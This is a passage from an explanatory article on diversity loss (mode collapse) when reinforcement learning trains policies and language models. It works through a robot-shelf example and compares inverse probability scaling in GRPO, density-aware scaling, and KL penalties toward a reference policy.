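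d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = p_i(r_i − r̄) − p_j(r_j − r̄)

Training multiplies each outcome's advantage over the average by that outcome's probability, because the policy learns more often from what it does more often. If two outcomes are equally good and both better than average, the more common one's lead in probability grows.

For example, suppose both shelves are worth 1 and dropping the banana is worth 0. The robot begins by using the top shelf 33% of the time and the bottom 27%, and it drops the banana the other 40%. Solving the equations gives the following path:

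| Dropped | Top shelf | Bottom shelf |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 33% | 27% |
| 3.6% | 60% | 36% |
| 0.7% | 70% | 30% |
| 0.1% | 81% | 19% |

The robot gets better at not dropping the banana and also loses its variety, although the reward is correct throughout.

Sinha and colleagues overstate their case in saying that collapse is inevitable even when rewards are equal. If every outcome earns the same reward, none is better than average and the formula gives no change. In the example, the drift depends on the remaining drops and slows as they become rare. But random variation in training can still upset an even balance, and nothing in the objective restores it.

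#### Dividing by how common an outcome is

Their remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each outcome's reward by its current probability, which cancels the advantage of common outcomes. They prove that, in the same simplified setting, the policy converges to producing each outcome with probability proportional to its reward. The robot would eventually use each shelf half the time and never drop the banana.

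They added the remedy to group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common way to train language models that samples a group of answers and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Each answer's share of the group serves as an estimate of its probability. They tested the remedy with a 4-billion-parameter model on puzzles with many valid solutions, and measured what share of the solutions the trained model could find.

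| Puzzle | GRPO | GRPO with the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Cause-and-effect graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures from a top view | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Logical expressions | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These gains are large but depend on the settings. The 43.9% came from the best of 15 combinations of group size and limits on the rescaling, and the others ranged from 17.6% to 42.2%. In a search for drug molecules, the remedy found 1,580 different molecules that scored above a demanding threshold, compared with 418 for an established method with the same budget.

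The method has to count how often an outcome repeats, which is impossible when no two outcomes are exactly alike. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) instead divides each outcome's reward by the density of outcomes around it. In a test on a square with four equally high peaks of reward, ordinary GRPO ended up at one peak every time, while the new version visited each of the four between 23.6% and 25.8% of the time. Its average reward was lower, at 4.59 compared with 6.96 for GRPO, because it also spread out over the slopes around each peak.

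A similar loss occurs with the bananas. For a top-shelf user, with rewards of 10, 5 and 0, a robot that chooses in proportion to reward uses the middle shelf a third of the time, and the average reward falls from 10 to 8.3. The proportions also depend on the zero point. Adding 10 to every reward gives 20, 15 and 10, and the robot would use the user's least favourite shelf 22% of the time. Comparisons can't determine the zero point, so choosing in proportion to reward works better for puzzles with a clear score than for rewards learned from people's preferences.

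#### Staying close to a varied policy

Developers more often rely on a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model before this training. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the policy that is best under such a penalty:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(R(y)/β)

Here π₀ is the reference policy, R is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Two outcomes with the same reward get the same multiplier, so they keep the ratio they had in the reference policy. If the reference policy is the robot's starting point in the example and β is 0.2, the best policy uses the top shelf 55% of the time and the bottom 45%, and drops the banana less than 1% of the time. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the best policy.

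But a penalty can't create variety that the reference policy lacks. It can also prevent the model from learning valid steps that the original model rarely takes, as *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) shows. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) compared such penalties with a method that keeps practising correct solutions found earlier in training. On one task, the model trained with a strong penalty kept a diversity score of 0.93, compared with 0.56 for the other method, and solved slightly more problems within eight attempts. On a mathematical task, the model trained with the same penalty solved 21% of problems, compared with 82% for the other method.

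When a robot has learned two rewards, its designer can serve both groups without either remedy by training one policy for each reward, as Myers and colleagues did in LunarLander, and using a separate rule to choose which policy to run. The rule can be to toss a coin or ask the user. Further training of either policy won't change how often that policy runs.
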